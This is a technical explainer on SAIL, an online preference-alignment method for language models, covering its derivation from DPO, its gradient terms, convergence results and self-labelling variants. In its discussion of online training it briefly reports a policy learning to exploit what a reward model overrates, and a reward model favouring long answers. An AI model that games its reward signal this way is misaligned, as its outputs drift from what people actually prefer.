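# SAIL: Self-Improving Efficient Online Alignment of Large Language Models

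## What SAIL is and the problem it addresses

SAIL, short for Self-Improving Efficient Online Alignment, is a method for training large language models to give responses that people prefer. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of techniques for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. Mucong Ding, Souradip Chakraborty, Furong Huang and five co-authors, most of them at the University of Maryland, released it as a preprint on 21 June 2024. They also presented it that year at TF2M, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. *SAIL* presents the method as a single formulation of online alignment and an efficient way to solve it.

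Much preference training uses a fixed set of human judgements. SAIL starts with such a set but, during training, mixes in examples for which the model itself generates new responses, judges which response is better, or both. It also changes the update rule to account for how each update alters the examples the model will produce next. "Self-improving" in the title refers to the model labelling some of its own training pairs, which it does in two of SAIL's three variants.

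The preprint's appendix includes code fragments, a link to an anonymous repository set up for the team's NeurIPS conference submission, and a plan to merge the method into TRL, an open-source library for this sort of training. Agrawal, one of the eight authors, restated the method in an undated master's paper, also titled *SAIL*, and added his own experiments on the small model GPT-2. Two years after the preprint, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who were outside the original group, analyzed the method's convergence in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*.

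### Learning a reward from pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. RLHF researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Before preference training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. Preference training starts from this model and keeps the policy close to it.

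RLHF learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to "just say you were busy" and adds that professors have to deal with it. The annotator picks the apology, so it is the winner $y_w$ and the other response is the loser $y_l$.

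To turn such verdicts into something a computer can maximize, RLHF assumes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Zeng and colleagues explain that the formula follows if a person perceives each response's reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever total is higher. The formula makes a substantive assumption about people, that they judge every response to a prompt on one common scale. SAIL relies on this assumption throughout and lists it as a limitation.

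Fitting the reward then means choosing the function that makes the recorded verdicts most probable, or equivalently minimizing

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the reward function scores the preferred response two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, and no amount of preference data can determine that number.

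### From reward to policy, and DPO

With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that earns the most of it without straying far from the SFT model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of separation. If the policy may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution:

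$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy reweights the SFT model so that each additional $\beta$ of reward multiplies a response's odds against any other response by $e$, about 2.72. $Z(x)$, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible response. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are already around $10^{51}$ possible responses of exactly ten tokens. Classic RLHF therefore approaches the solution by trial and error with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO, which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy. This works, but it needs extra networks in memory and can be unstable.

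Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the reinforcement learning by reading the solution backwards. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, set out the steps. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

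The intractable term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and vanishes when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one from the other. It is exactly the kind of per-prompt constant that preference data could never determine anyway. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

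The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ is the implicit reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, their implicit rewards differ by about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53.5% chance that the winner is preferred. The policy can therefore also serve as a reward model, and SAIL uses it in both roles.

### Offline and online training

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that it learns from a dataset collected beforehand. As the policy changes, it begins to write responses unlike any in the dataset, and the labels become less informative about its current behavior. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) documents a symptom of this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. As training continued, the policy became more accurate at picking the better response in unseen pairs, but its win rate against the model it started from peaked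 and then declined.

Online training draws new responses from the current policy and has a preference oracle label them. The oracle may be people, a stronger model or a reward model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) compared offline and online training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying how often they refreshed the copy of the model that writes the training responses. Offline DPO never refreshes this copy, while online DPO refreshes it after every update. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to 58.7% with online DPO. Refreshing only every hundred updates gave 58.9%, so responses need not be perfectly fresh. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, with a version of GPT-4 as judge, the win rates were 53.2% offline and 83.1% online. The chat result deserves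 a little more caution, because the reward model that labelled the chat responses favoured long ones and the online models' responses grew longer, though the benchmark's score corrects for length.

Theory also gives a reason to expect online training to do better. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, count the labelled pairs that a learner needs to come within an error $\varepsilon$ of the ideal policy. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model's responses cover those that matter for the ideal policy. A learner confined to the starting model's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case, while online DPO needs on the order of $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 requires $10{,}000C$ pairs in the first case and about $4.6C$ in the second. Online DPO needs fewer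 because each sufficiently large batch moves the policy closer to the target, which makes the responses in the next batch more informative. The proof concerns a simplified class of policies and assumes an oracle that labels exactly according to the Bradley-Terry model, which a model labelling its own pairs is not guaranteed to do.

It is less clear how much of the practical gain comes from fresh responses and how much from the labeller. Zhang and colleagues compared offline DPO with an iterative version in which a separate preference model, trained on the same original data, labels new responses over three rounds. The iterative version performed better at both model sizes they tried, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. But the separate preference model was also more accurate on generated responses than DPO's implicit reward, and they conclude that this model accounts for a substantial part of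 the advantage. This is a concern for SAIL because its self-labelling variants rely on the implicit reward.

Online training does not always outperform offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, one comparison used an external reward model to score 16 responses per prompt. Offline DPO gained roughly 0.6 over the baseline by step 200 and held it, whereas online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and fluctuated more. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit whatever the reward model overrates. Taken together, the results favour online training in most settings, provided that the source of labels remains reliable on the responses the policy produces as it changes.

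### A reward that shapes its own evidence

SAIL addresses a problem in the usual online approach to alignment. Developers train a policy on the current reward, collect labelled pairs of that policy's responses, refit the reward to those pairs, and repeat. The refitting step treats the pairs as fixed, even though they depend on the reward used to train the policy that generated them.

Suppose an early reward function overrates long answers. The best policy for it writes long answers, so in the next batch annotators compare long answers with one another, which earlier batches barely contained. A different reward function would have produced a different batch. Judging a reward function properly therefore requires measuring how well it predicts preferences among the responses its own best policy would write, and a loss computed on a fixed batch does not account for this.

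The natural way to write this down is as a bilevel problem, an optimization problem with a second one as its constraint:

$$\min_r\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\,x,\;\; y_1,y_2 \sim \pi^*_r(\cdot \mid x),\;\; (y_w,y_l) \sim p^*}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \pi^*_r = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

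The upper level fits the reward, and the lower level finds the best policy for it. Ordinary RLHF has both of these steps. The subscript on the first expectation is new. It means that the responses come from $\pi^*_r$, which changes whenever $r$ does, and that the oracle $p^*$ labels them.

The bilevel formulation of RLHF predates SAIL. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) used it in *PARL*, which shares five authors with SAIL and appeared at ICLR in 2024, and said that to their knowledge they were the first to do so. In standard bilevel problems in machine learning, the lower level cannot affect the distribution from which the upper level's data is drawn. This assumption fails in RLHF, and Chakraborty and colleagues identify that as the source of the difficulty. They tested their algorithm on simulated robot control, not on language models, and it cut the number of samples needed by up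 to 63%. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) worked on the same class of problems concurrently in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*. They describe it as a game between a leader, who designs the reward, and a follower, who responds with the best policy for it.

### Why a direct solution costs too much

To improve the reward by gradient descent, one must know how the best policy shifts when the reward changes slightly. Write $\nu$ for the reward's parameters, $\theta$ for the policy's, and $V(\nu,\theta)$ for the lower-level objective. No formula gives the best parameters $\theta^*(\nu)$ of a network directly, but at the optimum the gradient is zero: $\nabla_\theta V(\nu, \theta^*(\nu)) = 0$. This must stay true as $\nu$ varies. Differentiating it with respect to $\nu$ and rearranging gives

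$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\nu} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} V\big]^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{\theta\nu} V$$

The matrix in brackets is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $V$ for every pair of policy parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues derive this expression for PARL. The Hessian is manageable for a robot controller with a small network. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the largest size in SAIL's experiments, it has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take 128 exabytes, and the matrix would still have to be inverted. Training only ten million parameters would still leave $10^{14}$ entries. Numerical methods can avoid storing the matrix by working with its product with one vector at a time, but they add computation to every step. The formula also holds only at the lower level's optimum, so each reward update requires a round of policy training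 first. Finally, the formula assumes that the optimum is unique. Chakraborty and colleagues restrict their analysis to that case, but uniqueness is not guaranteed for a large neural network.

Shen and colleagues avoid second derivatives differently, by replacing the constraint with a penalty in the upper-level objective. The penalty grows with the gap between the current policy and the best one for the current reward. This first-order method for bilevel RLHF predates SAIL and needs only ordinary gradients, but an inner loop still has to estimate how well the best policy would do. SAIL adds a shortcut specific to the KL-regularized objective. The DPO identity expresses the reward through its own best policy, so substituting it into the upper level leaves one objective in the policy, with no inner problem to solve.

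### Other methods called SAIL

Two other methods share the acronym SAIL, but they are unrelated to the 2024 method for language models described here, and their results don't apply to it. Search-augmented instruction learning (Luo and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer from noisy search results. Self-Amplified Iterative Learning (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) aligns image-generating diffusion models with human preferences. It is easier to confuse with the method described here because it also has a model improve on its own output. He, Fu and colleagues report that it needs only 6% of the preference data that existing approaches require.

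## What the mathematics establishes

### One objective in the policy

The upper level of SAIL's two-level problem fits a reward to pairs of responses that the best policy for that reward would generate. Ding and colleagues use the DPO identity to replace each reward with the implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The $\beta \log Z(x)$ term cancels within each pair, as in DPO, leaving only the difference between the two implicit rewards.

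The lower level can now go. Its only job was to match each reward with its best policy, and the identity already contains that match. It also works in reverse: any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the best policy for its own implicit reward. Searching over rewards is therefore the same as searching over policies. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, and $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser, the problem becomes

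$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\,x,\;\; y_1,y_2 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\;\; (y_w,y_l) \sim p^*}\big[F_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)\big]$$

$$F_\theta(x,y_w,y_l) = \log \sigma(u_w - u_l)$$

$F$ is the log-likelihood of one labelled pair. DPO maximizes its average over a fixed dataset, whereas $J$ averages it over pairs drawn from the current policy. At the SFT model all implicit rewards are zero, so $J$ starts at $-\log 2 \approx -0.693$, and it can never rise above zero.

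The substitution is exact if the policy may be any distribution. A neural network can represent only some distributions, so optimizing $J$ searches only the rewards that correspond to them.

### The two parts of the gradient

The parameters $\theta$ enter $J$ twice, once in the choice of pairs and once in the score $F$ of each pair. The product rule therefore gives two terms. To see them, let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the policy's probabilities for the winner and the loser, let $p^*_{wl}$ be the oracle's probability of that verdict, and write the average as a sum:

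$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{y_w,\,y_l} 2\,\pi_w\,\pi_l\; p^*_{wl}\; F_\theta$$

The factor 2 appears because either of the two draws may turn out to be the winner. (The sum in the SAIL paper leaves out this factor and the oracle's probability $p^*_{wl}$; Wu and colleagues put both back.) Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, differentiating gives $\nabla J = T_1 + T_2$ with

$$T_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla \log \pi_w + \nabla \log \pi_l)\, F_\theta\big]$$

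$$T_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F_\theta\big] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - e^{F_\theta})(\nabla \log \pi_w - \nabla \log \pi_l)\big]$$

$T_2$ is the ordinary DPO gradient on fresh pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, by more when the policy's implicit rewards made that preference look unlikely. $T_1$ treats both responses alike. It has the form of a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, with $F$ as the reward for producing the pair. Neither term needs second derivatives, which makes the method computationally practical for a language model.

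Equation 10 of the SAIL paper misprints $T_1$, with the gradient for $y_w$ twice and none for $y_l$. Agrawal prints the correct version in his master's paper. He also multiplies $T_1$ by an adjustable weight $\lambda$, making the update $\lambda T_1 + T_2$, and found a $\lambda$ of about 0.3 effective for generating text with positive sentiment. Unless $\lambda$ is 1, the update is not the gradient of $J$.

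$F$ is large when the winner's implicit reward is much higher than the loser's. Two completely different responses with equal implicit rewards score $-0.693$, the same as two identical responses. Ding and colleagues say that $F$ is largest when the winner and loser are as diverse as possible, so $T_1$ encourages exploration by making the policy sample more varied responses. This is only partly right, because exploration usually means trying things whose value is uncertain, while $T_1$ favours pairs whose verdict is already predictable from the implicit rewards.

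$T_1$ is also noisy early in training. While the policy still equals the SFT model, $F$ is $-0.693$ for every pair and $T_1$ averages to zero, but its value for a single pair is not zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, $T_2$ multiplies the gradients from a pair by 0.05 and $T_1$ multiplies them by 0.693, about fourteen times as much. Policy-gradient methods commonly reduce such noise by subtracting a constant from the reward, which leaves the average unchanged, but the formula for $T_1$ has no such constant.

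### Whether maximizing J gives the RLHF optimum

If people's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, their true reward defines an ideal policy, the one that solves the KL-regularized RLHF problem for that reward. One would hope that $J$ peaks there. In general it doesn't, and splitting the expected loss into two parts shows why. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that the implicit rewards assign to one response beating the other. Then

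$$-J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\,x,\;\; y_1,y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,H(p^*) + D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta)\,\big]$$

$H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the label, which measures how unpredictable people's verdict on the pair is, even to someone who knows their preferences exactly. The KL term measures how far the policy's prediction is from people's actual preferences, and is zero at the RLHF optimum. The entropy would be constant with a fixed dataset, but here the policy chooses the pairs, so it can also lower the loss by producing pairs that are easier to judge.

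A small example, which comes from none of the papers, makes the effect concrete. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, the SFT model gives each a probability of one half, $\beta = 1$, and people prefer A 75% of the time. The true rewards then differ by $\log 3$, and the RLHF optimum is $\pi(A) = 0.75$. Write $p$ for $\pi(A)$. The policy's implied chance that A beats B is also $p$, so

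$$J(p) = 2p(1-p)\big[0.75 \log p + 0.25 \log(1-p)\big] - \big(1 - 2p(1-p)\big)\log 2$$

The first term covers draws that contain both responses, and the second covers draws of the same response twice, where each label has probability 1/2.

| $\pi(A)$ | Share of pairs with both responses | Average loss on those pairs | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (SFT model) | 50% | 0.6931 | −0.6931 |
| 0.70 (peak of $J$) | 42% | 0.5685 | −0.6408 |
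| 0.75 (RLHF optimum) | 37.5% | 0.5623 | −0.6441 |

At 0.75 the policy predicts people's preferences perfectly, but in 62.5% of its pairs people are equally likely to prefer either response. Moving back to 0.70 makes its predictions slightly worse but its pairs more informative, which is an improvement under $J$. In this example, the move loses only about 4% of the possible gain over the SFT model, as measured by the RLHF objective. The whole shift comes from $T_1$, because $T_2$ is zero at 0.75 and an update without $T_1$ would stay there. Agrawal's weighting with $\lambda = 0.3$ would settle at about 0.73.

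Excluding pairs of identical responses, which rarely occur when responses are long, removes the gap if there are only two possible responses, because only one kind of pair is left. It generally doesn't remove the gap if there are three or more. Suppose the RLHF optimum gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, again with a uniform SFT model and $\beta = 1$. People then prefer the first to the third 86% of the time, but the first to the second only 67% of the time. Preferences involving the third response are easier to predict, so $J$ rises if the policy produces this worst response slightly more often than the optimum does.

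SAIL's reduction is exact, so this property comes from the two-level problem itself, whose upper level also lets the reward influence which pairs it is fitted to. By contrast, $T_2$ alone, which is plain online DPO, has the RLHF optimum as a fixed point whenever the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the network can represent that optimum. The term SAIL adds to online DPO, $T_1$, therefore moves the solution away from the RLHF optimum. $T_1$ might still speed up training or help a network with limited capacity, but that would need experimental evidence.

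### What convergence proofs cover

The SAIL paper's list of contributions includes a procedure that "converges to ground truth with provable guarantees", but the body of the paper contains no theorem proving this. In an analysis that appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, Wu and colleagues say that a formal treatment had been lacking. If "ground truth" means the RLHF optimum, the examples above show that no such theorem can hold in general for the maximizer of $J$.

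Wu and colleagues ask a narrower question: does gradient ascent find the maximum of $J$ at all? The usual route to a global guarantee in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, is closed because it requires a reward that does not depend on the policy. They therefore study the curvature of $J$ directly, for log-linear policies:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top \psi(x,y)\big)$$

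Here $\psi$ is a vector of fixed features with norm at most one, and training changes only the weights $\theta$. The weights must stay within a distance $B_\theta$ of the SFT model's weights $\theta_0$, and every direction of change must alter the response distribution by a minimum amount, $\mu_F$. SAIL compares this to training only a language model's last layer. The comparison is approximate because such a model is log-linear in each next token but not in whole responses.

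SAIL's first theorem concerns strong concavity. A strongly concave function curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so it has one peak, which gradient ascent approaches quickly. The theorem guarantees that $J$ is strongly concave only where $\beta$ times the distance from $\theta_0$ is below about 0.174. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a distance of about 1.74.

As printed, however, the theorem is wrong. The proof splits the curvature into four parts and bounds the third with the wrong sign. The two-response setting supplies a counterexample, again not from the paper. Let the SFT model give A a probability of 0.25 instead of one half, with people still preferring A 75% of the time, and let $\theta$ be the log-odds of A. At the SFT model itself, where the distance is zero, the second derivative of $J$ is

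$$J''(\theta_0) = \tfrac{3}{32}\,\beta\,(1-\beta)$$

This is positive for every $\beta$ below 1, so $J$ curves upward where, according to the theorem, it curves downward. This strengthens the paper's broader claim that $J$ lacks the shape needed for a global guarantee.

### The penalized objective

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty:

$$J_\gamma(\theta) = J(\theta) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)\big]$$

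The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is typically the SFT model. SAIL calls the penalty a reverse KL, and its arguments are in the opposite order from those in the RLHF objective. For log-linear policies, the penalty has upward curvature of at least $\mu_F$ in every direction, so subtracting a large enough multiple of it makes the whole objective strongly concave.

This idea still holds despite the sign error, but the paper's formula for a sufficient $\gamma$ does not. A cruder bound elsewhere in the appendix can replace it. The curvature of $J$ never exceeds $40 \log(1 + e^{2\beta B_\theta}) + 32\beta + 2\beta^2$, so any $\gamma$ above that number divided by $\mu_F$ is enough. For $\beta = 0.1$ and $B_\theta = 1$, the number is about 35, and since $\mu_F$ is at most 1, this bound requires a $\gamma$ of at least about 35. A sharper analysis might lower this requirement considerably, but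 the tests that trained only the last layer used values of $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.1.

Assuming strong concavity, SAIL proves two rates for projected gradient ascent, which pulls the weights back whenever they leave the permitted region. The average squared gradient takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to fall to $\varepsilon$. The gap between the current value of $J_\gamma$ and its maximum takes on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples to fall to $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means 10,000 samples in the first case and about 460 in the second. SAIL cites an earlier rate of $1/\varepsilon^3$ for general two-level reinforcement learning, which means a million samples at the same $\varepsilon$.

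The proof of the second rate also needs a small repair. If the largest curvature is less than about 1.62 times the smallest, meaning that the objective curves by similar amounts in every direction, the printed argument shows that the error shrinks at each step. Otherwise it doesn't. But the appendix also proves that the weights themselves converge without this restriction, and the same rate follows from that result if the maximum lies inside the permitted region.

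These are rates of convergence to the maximizer of $J_\gamma$, which differs from both the maximizer of $J$ and the RLHF optimum. In the original two-response example, where $J$ peaks at 0.70 and the RLHF optimum is 0.75, the penalized objective peaks at about 0.67 for $\gamma = 0.1$, 0.58 for $\gamma = 1$, and 0.50 for $\gamma = 35$, where the policy has barely moved from the SFT model. Wu and colleagues bound the distance between the maximizers of $J_\gamma$ and $J$ by an expression with a factor of $\gamma$. The bound also assumes that $\gamma$ is large enough for strong concavity, so one can't close the gap simply by shrinking $\gamma$.

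The theorems also do not match the printed algorithm. Algorithm 1 samples pairs from the current policy, has them labelled, computes the average of $F$ minus the penalty, and differentiates that average with the sampled pairs held fixed. This produces $T_2$ and the gradient of the penalty, but not $T_1$. The theorems assume that the computed gradient equals the true gradient of $J_\gamma$ on average, which requires $T_1$, so they apply to the algorithm with $T_1$ added. Without the penalty, the printed algorithm is online DPO, and in the two-response example it would settle at 0.75.

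The most relevant result for ordinary neural networks is a modest one in the appendix. It omits the penalty and the log-linear assumption, and requires only that $J$ is smooth and that the gradient estimates are correct on average. $J$ starts at $-\log 2$ and cannot exceed zero, so it can rise by at most $\log 2$, and after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples the method must have passed a point where the squared gradient is below $\varepsilon$. That point may be a local peak or a flat stretch instead of the global maximum.

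### When the labels may be wrong

So far the oracle has reported people's preferences correctly. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, drop that assumption. They suppose that the true chance of one response beating another may differ from the oracle's by up to $\rho$ on every pair, and they train against the worst case. Let $h$ be the difference between the two log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ in a pair. If the first response wins with probability $p$, the expected loss is a straight line in $p$:

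$$-p \log \sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\beta h) = -\log\sigma(-\beta h) - p\,\beta h$$

Its slope is $-\beta h$, so moving $p$ by $\rho$ in the worse direction adds exactly $\rho\beta|h|$. Averaging over pairs gives

$$L_\rho(\theta) = -J(\theta) + \rho\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\,x,\;\; y_1,y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\,|h|$$

The formula holds for any policy with well-defined probability ratios, including neural networks. It replaces a search over all possible faulty oracles with one extra penalty on preferences that are stronger in the policy than in the SFT model. In the two-response example, $\rho = 0.1$ amounts to treating people's 75% preference for A as 65%, and the best policy moves from 0.70 to about 0.64. If people's preference on a pair is within $\rho$ of 50%, the worst-case oracle can reverse it.

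The convergence guarantee is narrower than the formula, covering only log-linear policies with a finite set of responses. The penalty is not convex, since the policy also determines the pairs over which it is averaged, but Li and colleagues show that its negative curvature is bounded. On the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labelled pairs are then enough to bring the weights close to a nearly stationary point, where there is almost no downhill slope. Setting $\rho$ to zero gives the same guarantee for plain SAIL. The gradient estimate of Li and colleagues includes $T_1$ as a "score correction", which Algorithm 1 of Wu and colleagues omits.

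The method was tested on a small simulated problem with twelve responses per prompt and an oracle biased by up to 0.075. Averaged over ten runs, the robust version reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 and the mean of $|h|$ from 0.49 to 0.0025. With the ideal oracle, its loss was 0.6931, against 0.6923 for plain SAIL. The SFT model's loss before any training is also 0.6931 ($\log 2$), so the robust policy became insensitive to faulty labels by learning almost nothing from the labels.

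*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) extends the approach from pairs to ranked lists. It replaces the Bradley-Terry model with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response, and allows up to a fraction $\rho$ of the probability to move from the observed ranking to others. The worst alternative always lists responses from lowest implicit reward to highest, so it can be found by sorting instead of trying every order. With lists of two and $\rho = 0$, the method reduces to SAIL with an external labeller. For log-linear policies, the online guarantee is again approximate stationarity after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, but the bound grows with the sixth power of the list's length, so going from two responses to four multiplies it by at least 64.

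The experiments suggest that the robust correction matters more than list length. When Qwen3-8B was trained without the correction, GPT-4 preferred its answer to the dataset's chosen one on 25.0% of prompts for lists of two and 23.8% for lists of four. With the correction at $\rho = 0.05$, the figures were 27.7% and 28.9%.

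## What the self-labelling formulas and the printed code do

The theory so far relies on a preference oracle to label every new pair. Ding and colleagues note that this oracle can be expensive or unavailable. Their alternative needs human labels only for the initial dataset and uses the policy to label new pairs.

### How the policy produces a label

The policy labels a pair by a random draw, using the probability that its implicit rewards, $u_1$ and $u_2$, give to the first response winning:

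$$p_\theta(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(u_1 - u_2)$$

A response that scores one point higher still loses 27% of these draws, so the policy's labels regularly contradict its own ranking.

SAIL combines these verdicts with the preferences in the initial dataset, $p_{\text{off}}$:

$$q_\theta = \lambda\, p_\theta + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{off}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the model's own preference, and it is unrelated to the $\lambda$ that Agrawal uses to scale $T_1$. The labels in $J$ now come from $q_\theta$ instead of the oracle.

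The formula can't be applied as written because $p_{\text{off}}$ has no value for the responses in $J$. Those responses come from the current policy, and no annotator has compared them. The experiments therefore mix whole examples instead of label probabilities. Each training example comes from the new source with probability $\lambda$, which the paper calls the distribution mixture weight, and is otherwise a dataset pair with its original label.

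### The third gradient term

Once the policy supplies labels, an update to the policy also changes the labels. The gradient therefore gains a term. For a given pair of responses, the expected score is the sum of $q_\theta F_\theta$ over the two possible verdicts. Differentiating $q_\theta$ while holding $F_\theta$ fixed gives

$$T_3 = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_1,y_2}\sum_{\text{verdicts}} F_\theta\,\nabla q_\theta = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_1,y_2}\sum_{\text{verdicts}} p_\theta\,F_\theta\,\nabla \log p_\theta = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)\sim p_\theta}\big[F_\theta\,\nabla F_\theta\big]$$

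The dataset's preferences drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$, and the last step follows because $F_\theta$ is the logarithm of $p_\theta$ for the given verdict. The final average is only over labels drawn from the model. Equation 13 of the SAIL paper starts from the mixture $q_\theta$ and doesn't show this change, but the code in the appendix correctly applies $T_3$ only to examples from the new source.

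Since $F\nabla F$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12 F^2$, the code only has to subtract $\tfrac12 F^2$, times an adjustable coefficient, from the DPO loss, which needs no extra pass through the network. A coefficient of 1 would give the exact gradient, because the share of self-labelled examples already accounts for $\lambda$. The best settings in the experiments used 0.2.

The convergence theorems of Wu and colleagues don't extend to this term. Their proof takes the label probabilities outside the derivative, which is valid only if those probabilities don't depend on the policy.

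### What self-labels contribute

What does a model learn from labels it drew from its own preferences? For a fixed pair of responses, a short calculation, which comes from none of the papers, answers this exactly. Let $p$ be the model's probability that the first response is better, and let $m = u_1 - u_2$ be the margin between the implicit rewards. The ordinary DPO gradient, averaged over self-made labels, is

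$$p\,\nabla\log p + (1-p)\,\nabla\log(1-p) = \nabla p - \nabla p = 0$$

At a margin of one point, 73% of the labels agree with the model's ranking, and each pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.27. The other 27% disagree, and each pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. These pushes cancel on average, so without $T_3$, self-labelling a fixed pair adds only noise.

The contribution of $T_3$, before any weighting, is

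$$\nabla p\,\log p - \nabla p\,\log(1-p) = m\,\nabla p = p(1-p)\,m\,\nabla m = -\nabla H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the label. Following this gradient lowers the entropy, so the model becomes surer of whichever order it already favours. If $m$ is positive it grows, and if $m$ is negative it becomes more negative. At $m = 0$ there is no push at all, and the push is strongest at a margin of about 1.5, where the model is 82% sure.

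This expression contains no term for human preferences. In the running example with two responses, the SFT model gives A and B equal probability and $\beta = 1$. If the policy generates and labels every pair, the objective has two equal peaks, at $\pi(A) \approx 0.86$ and $\pi(A) \approx 0.14$, and its lowest point between them is at the SFT model, where $\pi(A) = 0.5$. These values are the same whether people prefer A 75% or 25% of the time. Human labels have to move the policy off the midpoint, and self-labels then move it further in the same direction.

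New information about people can therefore come only from the dataset or from a reward model. Self-labels could still be useful, because training on human labels for some pairs also changes the network's preferences on similar pairs, and $T_3$ strengthens those changes. Researchers use the same idea, entropy minimization, to train classifiers on unlabelled data. It tends to help if the classifier is already mostly right and to entrench its errors otherwise. $T_3$ could plausibly entrench errors too, since Zhang and colleagues found the implicit reward less accurate on generated responses than a separate preference model.

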